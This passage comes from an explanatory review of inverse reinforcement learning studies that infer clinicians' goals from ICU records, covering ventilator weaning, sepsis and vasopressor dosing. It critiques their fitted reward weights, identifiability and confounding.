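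In this simulated hospital, 78% of patients survive under the policy estimated from the doctors' decisions, 78% when actions are chosen at random, and 88% under the best possible policy. Choudhary and colleagues explain that doctors rarely make poor decisions, so removing rare actions leaves mostly reasonable treatments.

But the simulated doctor is also less capable than a real one, because in each state it chooses treatments at random in the proportions that real doctors used. It has the same weakness as the imitator in the previous section, which gave the vasopressor to a random 40% of patients and could not pick out the grey ones.

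The benchmark is still useful for its intended purpose. An algorithm that reaches 88% has solved a difficult mathematical problem, and Choudhary and colleagues clearly warn against using the results to guide medical practice. But the benchmark would be a poor test of whether a method can recover doctors' objectives. A simulated doctor who does no better than chance shows little sign of wanting patients to survive, even if every real doctor behind the data wanted them to.

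### How much do recorded doses explain?

Park and colleagues asked whether these records contain enough information to learn better treatments. To learn that one dose is better than another, an algorithm needs records of similar patients who received different doses and then had different outcomes. If the records contain such cases, knowing the doses should help predict how ill a patient will become.

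They used records from 33,779 patients in MIMIC-IV and a second public database drawn from many American hospitals, divided into one-hour windows. They trained 81 models to predict changes in three measures of illness over the next 6, 12 and 18 hours. Some models received both the patient's recorded condition and the doses over the following hours, while others received only the condition or only the doses.

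Models trained without information about doses predicted nearly as well as models trained with it. The researchers also gave the models false doses during testing, by setting every dose to zero or shuffling doses between cases. The typical prediction error varied across true, zero and shuffled doses by no more than 0.05 standard deviations for two of the measures and 0.1 for the third.

Park and colleagues tested whether doctors always treat the same recorded condition in the same way, which would explain the result because the doses would then add no new information. They tried to predict doses from the patient's condition, and the predictions were poor, especially for fluid and for doses several hours ahead. So doctors gave different doses to patients who looked alike in the data, but those differences had no measurable connection with how the patients fared.

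Park and colleagues suggest that a range of doses may have similar effects, and that unrecorded patient characteristics or chance may explain the differences in outcome. They also acknowledge that their models may not have used the dose information well, and that filling in missing data may have made patients look more alike than they were.

Skilled treatment could produce the same result. Suppose a doctor gives each patient exactly enough vasopressor to reach the same blood pressure. Sicker patients need more, but all of them end up at the same pressure, so the dose does not predict it. If the data do not show how much each patient needed, the drug appears useless and the doctor's choice of dose appears arbitrary. An analyst could conclude that she did not care about blood pressure, although she adjusted every dose to control it.

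## Ventilator weaning and sedation: different weights, the same fit

The developers of the AI Clinician wrote their own objective. A year later, Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, tried to infer one from doctors' decisions about patients on ventilators. They concluded that doctors give high priority to keeping vital signs stable. They also published their reward function, the inferred weights and the scores of several alternatives, so readers can check how well the data support that conclusion.

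A ventilator pushes air into the lungs through a tube in the windpipe, and most patients need a sedative to tolerate it. Weaning means getting a patient off the machine. If doctors wait too long, the patient risks pneumonia, delirium and drug dependence. If they remove the tube too early, they may have to put it back, which is distressing and can lengthen the patient's stay. Doctors disagree about how best to balance these risks.

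### A reward with seven weights

Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*, had already used offline reinforcement learning to recommend when to wean patients and how much sedative to give. They based their reward on guidelines from clinicians at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, but found that the results were sensitive to the relative weights of its parts. They suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a remedy. Yu and colleagues kept the same three components and inferred the weights, C1 to C7:

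- **Vital signs.** C1 multiplies a score for keeping breathing rate, heart rate and blood pH within their desired ranges. C2 multiplies a penalty for changes of more than 20% from one step to the next.
- **Off the ventilator.** The patient's score rises by C3 when the tube comes out and by C4 for each further step without it. It falls by C5 for each of three oxygenation criteria that the patient fails. These concern the oxygen level in the blood, the share of oxygen in the air supplied, and the pressure the ventilator keeps in the lungs between breaths.
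- **On the ventilator.** C6 applies to each further step on the machine. The score falls by C7 when a patient goes back on it.

Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and together they add up to 1.

Yu and colleagues selected 707 admissions from MIMIC-III in which the patient received the sedative propofol, and used 566 for training and 141 for testing. They divided the records into ten-minute steps, 285,500 for training and 150,100 for testing. The state has 13 variables, including whether the patient is on the ventilator but not the current propofol dose. At each step the doctor can take one of eight actions: ventilator on or off, combined with one of four propofol levels.

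Both studies excluded patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or did not leave hospital alive. Prasad and colleagues reasoned that deaths in intensive care mostly have causes beyond weaning, so a better weaning policy would be unlikely to prevent them. Excluding these patients may reduce noise, but because everyone left in the data survived, the weights cannot reflect how much extra time on a ventilator doctors would accept to reduce the risk of death. The data also omit any case in which a doctor removed the tube too early and the patient died, which makes early removal look safer than it was.

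### Why apprenticeship learning failed

Yu and colleagues first tried apprenticeship learning, an older method. For each feature in the reward, such as time on the ventilator, it calculates the average total per patient under the doctors' policy. It then adjusts the weights until the best policy for those weights produces similar totals, but in this case the learned policy never converged.

They traced the failure to features that depend on the length of stay and the number of times a breathing tube is inserted or removed. Both depend on the patient's circumstances, shortages in intensive-care wards and doctors' personal preferences, but the state has no variables for the shortages or the preferences.

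Suppose two patients come off the ventilator after three days. One leaves the unit a day later because someone else needs the bed, while the other leaves four days later, in a quiet week. The second patient accumulates 432 more ten-minute steps off the ventilator, and a method that compares totals treats the difference as something the doctors wanted.

Yu and colleagues then switched to Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which scores decisions one at a time. Stays of different lengths no longer prevented convergence, but reasons missing from the records still affected the decisions. If a tube stays in for twelve hours overnight because nobody senior is there to remove it, the method counts 72 separate decisions to continue ventilation.

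### How the Bayesian method fits the weights

For each candidate set of weights, the method needs Q, the total reward to expect from each action. Yu and colleagues estimated Q by fitted Q-iteration, which does not need a model of how patients' conditions change:

1. Take a sample of recorded steps and calculate the reward for each under the candidate weights.
2. Train a regression model, in this case a set of decision trees, to predict the reward from the state and action. This is the first estimate of Q.
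3. To each step's reward, add the discounted value of the best action in the next state, according to the current estimate. Train the model again on these totals.
4. Repeat until the estimates settle, which took around 40 rounds.

The Boltzmann formula then turns these Q values into a probability for each recorded decision. The algorithm moves to a neighbouring set of weights, repeats the calculation, and favours weights that make the doctors' decisions more probable. The prior was uniform, so all weights started out equally probable.

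The weights settled at [0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28, 0.02]. Yu and colleagues report only this one set, though a Bayesian method can also show how widely the plausible weights are spread, which would have been useful here.

### A gap of 0.4 percentage points

Yu and colleagues compared the inferred weights with equal weights and with three random sets. The scores below are the shares of test steps in which each policy matched the doctors:

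| Weights, C1 to C7 | Ventilator | Propofol | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred: 0.26, 0.06, 0.18, 0.12, 0.08, 0.28, 0.02 | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal: 1/7 each | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Random A: 0.14, 0.24, 0.15, 0.19, 0.07, 0.07, 0.14 | 45.7% | 51.0% | 23.5% |
| Random B: 0.08, 0.17, 0.16, 0.18, 0.29, 0.10, 0.02 | 35.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Random C: 0.07, 0.19, 0.12, 0.21, 0.26, 0.04, 0.11 | 34.9% | 54.1% | 17.2% |

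Yu and colleagues were surprised that the inferred and equal weights performed so similarly despite being so different. They still interpreted the differences as doctors' priorities. Because C1 and C6 were well above 1/7, they concluded that doctors care most about keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator.

The 0.4-percentage-point gap is about 600 of the 150,100 test steps. An average test stay has about 1,065 steps, so disagreement about the dose for little more than half of one patient's stay could produce the gap. Yu and colleagues give no confidence interval. The test stays were also about twice as long on average as the training stays, which suggests that a few very long stays may strongly influence the scores.

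The propofol scores are even weaker evidence of a preference for stability. Random C has a C1 of 0.07, about a quarter of the inferred value, yet it matched 54.1% of propofol decisions, almost the same share as the inferred weights did.

Even if the inferred weights clearly performed better, they would not establish a ranking of goals, because they multiply quantities of different sizes. C1 applies to three vital signs at every step. C2 matters only if a vital sign changes by more than 20% in ten minutes, which is probably rare in the smoothed data. C7 matters only when a patient goes back on the ventilator. The data therefore contain little information about C2 and C7, and their low weights may not reflect doctors' priorities.

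The score for blood pH has a further problem with units. The published formula compares each vital sign with its limits, and a heart rate well within its range scores about 1.5, while one well outside scores about 0.5. But pH varies by only tenths of a unit, so with limits of 7.3 and 7.5, a healthy pH of 7.4 scores 0.550 and a dangerously low 7.0 scores 0.548. Unless the researchers rescaled pH first, pH barely affects their measure of stability.

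Yu and colleagues also examined which patient variables had the most influence on each policy. Under the inferred weights, these were age, heart rate and breathing rate, and they concluded that doctors pay more attention to stability than to oxygenation. The pattern was much the same under equal weights, so it can't be evidence for the inferred weights. A variable such as age can also help predict a decision without being something the doctor wants to change.

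Yu and colleagues also divided the test stays by how well weaning went, classing a stay as expert if the patient needed only one intubation and passed the breathing tests. The inferred weights matched 44.5% of propofol decisions in the expert stays and 63.4% in stays with several intubations, compared with 44.4% and 62.8% for equal weights. The method was therefore best at predicting decisions in stays classed as non-expert, and Yu and colleagues suggest that experts' rewards are harder to infer. But a patient may need a second intubation because of a weak airway or a new infection, so the label may reflect the patient's condition rather than the doctor's skill.

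### A rule that repeats the last action

The 99.7% match on ventilation is less impressive than it sounds, because doctors rarely change a patient's ventilator status from one ten-minute step to the next. A rule that repeats the status from ten minutes earlier would be wrong only when a patient goes on or comes off the ventilator.

If we assume an average of two such changes per stay, the rule makes 282 errors in the 141 test stays and scores 99.8%. It scores 99.7% with three changes and 99.6% with four. The average would have to be much higher for the rule to score poorly. A model could easily learn this rule, because its state includes whether the patient is on the ventilator.

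A later study is consistent with this. Yu, Ren and Dong (2020), in *Supervised-actor-critic reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, used the same reward with two other learning methods, both of which had access to the current ventilator status. The methods matched 99.48% and 99.55% of ventilator decisions, but each matched only 41.5% of propofol decisions.

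*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) calls this the copycat problem. In its example, a driver waits at a red light and moves off when it turns green. A rule that repeats the driver's previous action is right at every moment except when the driver starts to move, but a car that followed it would never move. In six simulated robot tasks, the paper found that imitators' actions were easier to predict from their previous actions than experts' actions were. Imitators with a stronger tendency to repeat their actions generally performed worse.

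A ventilator policy of this type would match nearly all of the doctors' decisions but never take anyone off the machine. The published scores don't show whether the inferred policy did better when doctors removed a tube, and a separate score for those decisions would be more informative. Prasad and colleagues' earlier policy matched only about 85% of ventilator decisions, fewer than a rule that uses no information about the patient would match. However, a useful policy has to disagree with doctors sometimes to recommend earlier weaning.

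The short time steps make the problem worse. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* points out that dividing a two-hour infusion into ten-minute steps turns one action into twelve. The Bayesian method multiplies the probabilities of all twelve steps, so it counts one decision to leave an infusion running as twelve pieces of evidence about what the doctor wants.

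Propofol doses vary more than ventilator status, but matching them does not identify the objective either. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) compares two policies for sedation and pain relief that both agreed closely with recorded doses overall. Mortality was lower among patients whose propofol doses were closer to one policy and higher among those whose doses were closer to the other. The policy associated with lower mortality tended to recommend smaller doses, so the pattern may partly reflect healthier patients needing less sedation. Still, two policies can both agree closely with doctors and differ in ways that matter to patients.

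### Is C6 a cost or a reward?

Yu and colleagues describe C6 as the penalty for each additional hour on the ventilator, but their equation puts a plus sign in front of it, so the equation as printed rewards continued ventilation. Prasad and colleagues' 2017 equation has the same plus sign, though they also describe time on the ventilator as a negative reward. The discrepancy seems to have carried over from the earlier study.

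This could be a misprint, which matters because C6 is the largest inferred weight and its sign determines whether doctors apparently wanted to shorten or prolong ventilation. The published scores offer a way to check.

If C6 is a penalty, the inferred weights give each further step on the ventilator a score of −0.28 and removing the tube a score of +0.18. Even if the patient fails all three oxygenation criteria, removal scores 0.18 − 3 × 0.08 = −0.06, still better than −0.28. Unless vital signs became much worse afterwards, the best policy would take patients off the ventilator immediately. But every patient in the data spent at least 24 hours, or 144 steps, on the ventilator, so this policy should match the doctors' decisions poorly.

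The plus sign fits the scores better. The table below gives the ventilator part of the reward for a patient who meets all three criteria:

| Weights | Stay on | Come off | Stay off | Go back on | Ventilator match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.12 | −0.02 | 99.7% |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 | −0.14 | 99.6% |
| Random A | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.19 | −0.14 | 45.7% |
| Random B | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | −0.02 | 35.5% |
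| Random C | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 | −0.11 | 34.9% |

With the inferred and equal weights, changing the ventilator status never gives a higher immediate reward than leaving it alone. All three random sets of weights reward coming off the ventilator more than staying on it, and all three match clinicians' decisions poorly. The large difference in scores probably reflects whether the weights encourage the policy to leave the ventilator status unchanged.

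If the plus sign is correct, however, the inferred objective is hard to believe. For a patient who has recovered and is breathing alone, staying off the ventilator for the next hour scores 6 × 0.12 = 0.72, while going back on scores −0.02 + 5 × 0.28 = 1.38. If we ignore any effect on vital signs and the discount for later rewards, a doctor with this objective would put recovered patients back on the ventilator.

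The fitted policy presumably did not do this often, since it matched the doctors so closely. Doctors rarely reinsert a tube, so the algorithm may have had too few examples to learn what would follow. A high C6 more plausibly reflects that a patient on a ventilator is nearly always still on it ten minutes later.

### Several acceptable sets of weights

In *Defining Admissible Rewards for High-Confidence Policy Evaluation*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez (2019) looked for all the sets of weights that met two conditions, rather than for a single set. The resulting policy must not perform too differently from the doctors', and past records must contain enough decisions like the policy's to evaluate it with reasonable confidence.

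The researchers applied this method to 6,883 admissions from MIMIC-III, using hourly steps and penalties for spending more than 48 hours on the ventilator, needing the breathing tube put back in, and having abnormal vital signs off the ventilator. The acceptable weights were concentrated where the penalty for abnormal vital signs was large. This fits the researchers' view that doctors tend to be cautious about weaning.

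But the acceptable set also included very different priorities. When the researchers started with a reward that penalised only long ventilation, their search for the nearest acceptable weights ended with 0.82 on long ventilation. When they started with one that penalised only putting the tube back, the search ended with 0.82 on that. They aimed to help someone design a usable reward, so they could leave the choice between these weights to the designer. Anyone who wants to know what doctors value would need other evidence to choose.

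### The same approach in sepsis

Chao Yu, lead author on the ventilator study, also applied inverse reinforcement learning to sepsis. *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment* (Yu, Ren and Liu, 2019), a conference poster, used a decision tree to find the variables most important for mortality and then inferred their weights in a reward function. The poster highlights blood oxygen pressure and prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot.

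Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, developed this further with 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III. They combined the two variables with measures from sepsis guidelines: blood pressure, two organ failure scores, and lactate, which often rises when tissues lack oxygen. They tried seven combinations and inferred the weights for each. The best one included blood pressure, lactate, oxygen pressure and prothrombin time. Its policy had an estimated patient mortality of 11.3%, compared with 14.5% for the doctors' policy.

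Yu and Huang obtained this estimate from past records as follows:

1. Group patients' conditions into 300 states. Use 80% of the data to estimate the expected return, or total reward, for each combination of state and treatment under the doctors' policy.
2. In the remaining 20%, label each state according to whether the patient eventually died. Group the cases by expected return and calculate the average mortality in each group. This gives a curve in which mortality falls as expected return rises.
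3. Estimate the new policy's expected return by off-policy evaluation, using a method that combines reweighted past cases with a model's predictions.
4. Read the mortality for that return off the curve. The doctors' return of −0.0294 corresponds to 14.5%, and the best policy's return of 0.2307 corresponds to 11.3%.

The last step assumes that a policy that increases the return will reduce mortality by as much as the curve suggests. But the curve compares different patients under the doctors' policy. Those with high returns may have survived because they were less ill to begin with, and raising a very ill patient's return doesn't make that patient as likely to survive as they were. The estimate also assumes no hidden confounders, such as greyness in the example of the hundred patients.

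Yu and Huang give a margin of 0.4 percentage points for the headline estimate of 11.3%, but this does not cover errors in these assumptions. Estimated mortality ranged from 11.3% to 17.2% across the seven combinations, so the apparent benefit depends heavily on which measures the researchers include.

It is also unclear what objective they inferred, because they do not publish the weights. As printed, the lactate term is the later value minus the earlier one, so a positive weight would reward rising lactate, usually a bad sign. A positive weight on prothrombin time would likewise reward slower clotting. The fitted weights may have been negative, however. The decision tree selected variables because they predicted death, but doctors may not have been trying to change them, and fluid or a vasopressor may not improve them.

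The learned policy also conflicts with the reason for using inverse reinforcement learning. The 2019 poster describes the recorded treatments as "presumably optimal". If doctors were close to optimal for the inferred reward, the best policy for that reward should resemble theirs. Yet the learned policies generally gave about 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor, and tended towards medium doses of both where doctors most often gave high ones. Either the reward does not explain the doctors' decisions, or the algorithm's estimates of the effects of treatment were wrong. Confounding could make those estimates wrong, because the algorithm has no data on which patients looked closest to death.

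## What doctors want from blood-pressure drugs: two studies of one database

Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, asked what clinicians are trying to achieve when they give vasopressors to patients with sepsis. They thought it would be hard to get a full list of considerations by asking clinicians, and they hoped to find out whether clinicians' true goals match their stated ones. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management*, asked nearly the same question about treating low blood pressure in intensive care generally. Both studies used the MIMIC-III database.

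The first study inferred a score for each combination of a patient's condition and a dose. The second scored only the patient's condition, in a form that clinicians could read, and an intensive-care doctor reviewed the result. The change matters because scores of the first type can fit doctors' decisions perfectly without describing anything doctors want.

### Feature expectations and margins

Lee and colleagues used apprenticeship learning, the method that never converged on Yu and colleagues' ventilator data. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as having normal blood pressure or receiving a drug. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of these features per patient, with later ones discounted. They are useful because a policy's value is then a weighted sum of its totals:

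value of a policy = w₁ × (expected total of feature 1) + w₂ × (expected total of feature 2) + …

Two policies with the same totals have the same value whatever the weights are. So an algorithm that reproduces the doctors' totals does as well as the doctors by their own standard, even if it infers the wrong weights.

To infer the weights, max-margin methods look for a reward under which the doctors' policy beats every rival policy by at least a fixed margin. Here is an invented example in which each patient stays for 20 four-hour windows and there is no discount:

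| Policy | Windows with normal pressure | Windows with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 15 | 6 |
| Never treat | 9 | 0 |
| Always treat | 16 | 20 |

Suppose the doctors' policy must outscore both rivals by at least one point. Among the weights that achieve this, the method picks those with the smallest sum of squares, which are 0.256 for a window of normal pressure and −0.090 for a window with the drug. The doctors' policy then scores 3.3 and each rival 2.3. On these weights, doctors want normal pressure, dislike giving the drug, and would accept about 2.9 windows of treatment for one more window of normal pressure.

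The exchange rate of 2.9 comes from the rule about small weights. With larger weights, the doctors would still outscore the rivals by the required margin at any exchange rate between 1 and 14. To narrow this range, the algorithm computes the best policy for the current weights, adds it to the list of rivals and solves for the weights again. It repeats these steps until the latest rival's totals are close to the doctors'.

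Lee and colleagues print the margin with the wrong sign, presumably a misprint, so a weight of zero on every feature would satisfy all the conditions. But Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, argue that max-margin methods in general have no unique solution and that zero weights can be a solution.

### Why the search started from imitation

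Someone training a robot can find a rival policy's totals by running it in a simulator and counting. Lee and colleagues couldn't try rival policies on patients, and they had no reliable simulator of sepsis. They had only the decisions that doctors had already made, so they trained a neural network to estimate the totals. It uses the same recursion as Q, with features φ in place of the reward:

μ(s, a) = φ(s, a) + γ × (expected μ in the next state, if the rival policy chooses the next dose)

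All the recorded steps come from the doctors' policy, so if a rival policy gives high doses to patients with normal pressure, the data contain few similar cases. The network then has to estimate how those patients would fare from little evidence. A bad estimate distorts the rival's totals, which in turn distorts the weights and the next rival policy. Max-margin inference needs these totals in every round, so an early error can affect the rest of the search.

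Lee and colleagues therefore began from a policy close to the doctors' own. They trained an imitation network to predict both the doctor's dose and the patient's condition in the next window, and took the features for the reward from its hidden layers. These features were combinations of variables that helped predict doses and next conditions, rather than clinical quantities such as "normal pressure".

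This was a sensible way to handle a shortage of data. It also makes the inference depend on imitation twice, because the method starts from imitation and then has to express the doctors' goals in terms that imitation supplies.

### 79% against 80%

The researchers selected 17,898 patients with sepsis. They prepared the data much as in the standard sepsis pipeline, with at most 20 windows per patient. The state had 46 variables, including fluids and mechanical ventilation, so the action was only the vasopressor dose, at one of five levels. Lee and colleagues used 80% of the data for training and measured action matching on the rest:

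| Method | Match with doctors' doses |
|---|---|
| Imitation model that started the search | 80% |
| Policy from Lee and colleagues' inferred reward | 79% |
| Policy from an older inverse method, LSTD-μ | 39% |
| Policy from another older inverse method, SCIRL | 36% |
| Ordinary imitation model | 29% |
| Random choice | 20% |

The top two scores are indistinguishable because Lee and colleagues give margins of 2 points for the first and 5 for the second. Their method did not converge without the imitation start.

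They stress that the starting policy is not itself inverse reinforcement learning. In their view, when the best policy for an inferred reward resembles the doctors' policy, the method has found a reward that produces the behaviour, not just mimicked it. The table gives this view some support, because the two older methods had the same starting policy and features, yet their policies moved far from the doctors'. A good start doesn't guarantee a good match, so the inferred reward must contain real information about doctors' decisions.

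Chang and colleagues developed a different inverse method for low blood pressure, also using MIMIC-III. Early in training, they pulled its policy towards an imitation model. The policy matched 74.7% of decisions with this pull and 12.9% without it. They warn that a policy can get good accuracy from this kind of help alone, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the reward is right.

It is also hard to judge how good 79% is. In the hospitals where Komorowski and colleagues tested the AI Clinician, doctors gave vasopressors 17% of the time, so a rule of never giving one would have matched 83% of decisions. Lee and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure for their patients. If most of their windows had no vasopressor, the ordinary imitation model should have beaten 29% just by learning to predict none. Either the doses were more evenly spread in their data, or that model was not trained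 properly.

### A reward that restates the policy

Lee and colleagues plotted the inferred reward for a high dose and for no dose against three measurements. When blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelets were few, the reward favoured the high dose and penalised doing nothing. Clinical experts found these patterns sensible. But doctors give vasopressors to such patients, so the inferred reward may reflect only this practice.

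A reward can restate a policy. Suppose, for example, that doctors facing a patient with low pressure give a high dose 80% of the time and nothing 20% of the time. Let the reward for each action be the logarithm of its probability, which is −0.22 for the high dose and −1.61 for nothing. In the Boltzmann model with α = 1, a doctor who ignores the future will choose these actions in proportion to exp(−0.22) and exp(−1.61), or 80% and 20% of the time. If the analyst builds the reward for every other state in the same way, every state has the same value, so the doctor loses nothing by ignoring the future.

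This reward fits every decision as well as any reward can. The analyst needed no information about what the drug does, and the reward describes a doctor who doesn't care what happens to the patient next.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove a general version for a Boltzmann-type expert whose policy gives every action some chance. For any values assigned to the states, exactly one reward function produces both that policy and those values. If the values are all zero, that reward function is the logarithm of the policy. With five doses, each state has five unknown rewards, but the policy supplies only four independent numbers because the five probabilities add up to 1. One number per state therefore remains undetermined, however many patients the analyst observes.

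Lee and colleagues' features make this outcome more likely. In their plots, the preferred dose changes with blood pressure, which a weighted-sum reward can produce only if its weights on the patient's features differ between doses. The last layer of an imitation network typically scores doses in the same way, so a reward of this form that uses such a network's features can reproduce the network's policy very closely.

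The platelet plot is the clearest sign that the reward describes patients rather than doctors' goals. Vasopressors do not treat a low platelet count. The two go together in the data because patients with severe sepsis often have falling platelets and often need vasopressors. The evidence for blood pressure has the same form, so readers need medical knowledge to conclude that doctors give vasopressors to raise blood pressure and not to change platelet counts.

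Restating the policy becomes a practical problem when circumstances change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) trained a simulated agent to walk around a wall to a target, then moved the wall. Rewards that depended on both state and action encouraged the agent to repeat its old, now-blocked route. A reward that depended only on the agent's position led it to the target by the new route. In a second test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Among the learned rewards, only the one based on state alone produced a new way of moving forward, though its score of 130 was well below the 316 achieved with the true reward.

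The hospital equivalent would be a stronger vasopressor that works at half the usual dose. A doctor who wants a pressure of 65 would halve the dose. A reward for "high dose when pressure is low" would still favor the old dose.

### Rewards on the patient's state alone

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez therefore let the reward depend only on the patient's condition. Under such a reward, a doctor can prefer one dose to another only because of where each is likely to lead. They adapted Fu and colleagues' method, in which two models compete. It works as follows:

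1. Start with an imitation policy.
2. Simulate courses of treatment under the current policy.
3. Train a second model, the discriminator, to tell real steps from simulated ones. Each step consists of the patient's condition, the treatment and the next condition.
4. Give each step a reward that rises with the discriminator's confidence that the step is real.
5. Update the policy to earn more of this reward, and return to step 2. Ideally, the process ends when the discriminator can no longer tell the policy's steps from the doctors'.

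Left unrestricted, this procedure also ends with the logarithm of the policy, as Fu and colleagues showed. They avoided this by splitting the discriminator's score into two parts:

g(s) + [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

The first part, g, is the reward on the patient's state. The bracketed part is the shaping term, the type of bonus that leaves the best policy unchanged. It lets the discriminator score a step as promising without counting the new condition as desirable in itself. For example, a doctor may be pleased by a rise in urine output only because it suggests that the patient will recover. Ideally, Φ would account for that prospect, and g would contain only what the doctor values for its own sake.

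Fu and colleagues proved that g equals the true reward, apart from a constant, when the true reward depends only on the state, each action always has the same outcome in a given state, and the states meet a condition on how they connect. Patients' responses to treatment are less predictable. For random outcomes, Cao and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition, which is that there are as many actions with independent effects as possible next states. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez had 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid, far fewer than the number of conditions that a patient described by 18 changing measurements can move to. Without a guarantee that g matches the true reward, some of what doctors value may end up in Φ, which nobody inspects.

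There may also be no state-only reward that explains the doctors' decisions. With 25 treatments, each state gives 24 comparisons, and the values of the states have to explain all of them at once. Cao and colleagues show that this is possible only for some policies. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also write that doctors keep vasopressor doses low to avoid shock caused by the drug itself, a consideration their reward leaves out. A reward on the patient's condition can include this only if the harm appears in the variables it uses. If doctors dislike the drug for other reasons, as the clinician in the example of the hundred patients did, the method has to attribute their restraint to something else.

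The simulated courses in step 2 bring back the problem of unrecorded signs. To predict what follows a treatment, the simulator finds the most similar recorded patients who received it and copies the subsequent course of one of them. This keeps the simulation close to real data. But in the example of the hundred patients, every recorded patient who received the vasopressor looked grey. If the policy gave the drug to a patient who didn't look grey, the simulator would copy the course of one who did, and the drug would seem harmful. Where there were too few similar cases, the simulator could widen the search or use patients who had received a neighbouring dose, which would blur the difference between doses.

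### 243 combinations of five measurements

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted a reward that doctors could check. In interviews, intensive-care doctors said they tended to think in categories, with a blood pressure being acceptable or worrying. So the researchers divided each of five measurements into low, medium and high, and gave every combination its own reward. They chose the five with clinicians:

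- mean blood pressure
- heart rate
- urine output
- creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail
- lactate

The algorithm learned where to put the boundaries between low, medium and high. Five measurements with three levels each give 3⁵ = 243 combinations. All 18 recorded measurements would have given about 387 million, so the list had to be short. A penalty on large weights pushed most of the rewards towards zero, leaving 73 of the 243 with non-negligible values.

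The study covered 16,502 adults, with 6 to 360 hours of data each, in half-hour steps. The patient's state contained much more information than the reward. Besides the 18 measurements, it included 11 fixed facts, such as age and severity scores at admission, and 18 markers for whether each measurement was new. These markers, which the policy could use but the readable reward could not, may reflect some of the doctor's suspicions, as test orders do.

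The imitation policy matched 73.7% of decisions. A policy based on an unrestricted neural-network reward, which also depended only on the patient's state, matched 71.1%, and one based on the readable reward matched 64.4%. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez say that moving from the unrestricted reward to the readable one sacrifices little, while Chang and colleagues call the readable reward's result much lower. Per 1,000 decisions, the policy based on the readable reward matched 67 fewer than the one based on the unrestricted reward and 93 fewer than the imitation policy.

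In most of its errors, the policy chose the next dose up or down. The main disagreements came at high doses. The researchers suspect that their five measurements and learned boundaries can't capture extreme cases, where doctors may be responding to many other factors. In these cases, an error could do the most harm and an observer would most like to know what the doctor was weighing up. The researchers also note that some actions were much more common than others, so a good overall match can hide poor performance on the rarer decisions.

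Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez also tried to summarise the unrestricted reward with a decision tree that had 243 end points, the same as the number of combinations in the readable reward. The typical error was very large, at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. They took this as evidence that their readable reward was simpler. It also suggests that the two rewards differ in substance, so the data supported at least two quite different accounts of doctors' goals. The readable account fit the data less well.

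### One intensivist reads the reward

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to a practising intensive-care specialist. They did not show him the unrestricted reward because they had no clear way to summarise it.

He agreed with most of what he saw. The reward rose with blood pressure and urine output, which he confirmed vasopressors and fluids are meant to raise. The upper boundary for blood pressure made sense to him, and the lower boundary for urine output matched the level at which he would act. Heart rate, lactate and creatinine generally affected the reward in the direction he associated with better health. The researchers suggest that doctors may be protecting these implicitly, although the treatments don't target them.

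The lower boundary for blood pressure was about 47 mmHg, which was lower than he expected and below the recommended minimum of 65. He thought 47 could still make sense as a level to avoid, because a doctor might act at 55 to prevent a fall to 47. The boundaries for the other three measurements also differed from his. He reasoned that blood pressure and urine output are the main targets of treatment, so the signals for everything else would be weaker.

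He rejected one pattern as counterintuitive. Among the small and intermediate rewards, the model sometimes put more weight on creatinine than on blood pressure, but he pointed out that vasopressors and fluids can do little to change creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez think the inconsistency may arise because their reward reproduces doctors' behaviour only approximately.

His objection has a mathematical basis. If creatinine follows the same course whatever the doctor does, a reward for low creatinine adds the same amount to the value of every treatment, so it can't affect the choice between them. The doctors' decisions then contain no information about how much they care about creatinine. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a negative result for variables that the agent's actions don't affect. A large creatinine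 penalty is therefore probably an artefact, but a small one would not show that doctors don't care about their patients' kidneys.

The review made the intensivist more confident about choosing a reward for reinforcement learning. It also persuaded him that he and his colleagues were pursuing the goals he had thought they were.

### Would he have rejected a wrong reward?

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez accept that other readable rewards might also fit the decisions. They rely on human inspection to catch rewards that aren't sensible, and write that validation by experts "protects us from catastrophic outputs".

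This claim is reasonable for gross errors. Chang and colleagues compared two rewards for treating low blood pressure, one built from straight lines and one from curves. The rewards matched 74.8% and 74.7% of doctors' decisions, respectively. Yet the straight-line reward implied that lower systolic pressure and a deeper coma were better. Action matching could not separate the two rewards, but a doctor could do so quickly. The intensivist's objection to the creatinine penalties is a smaller success of the same kind.

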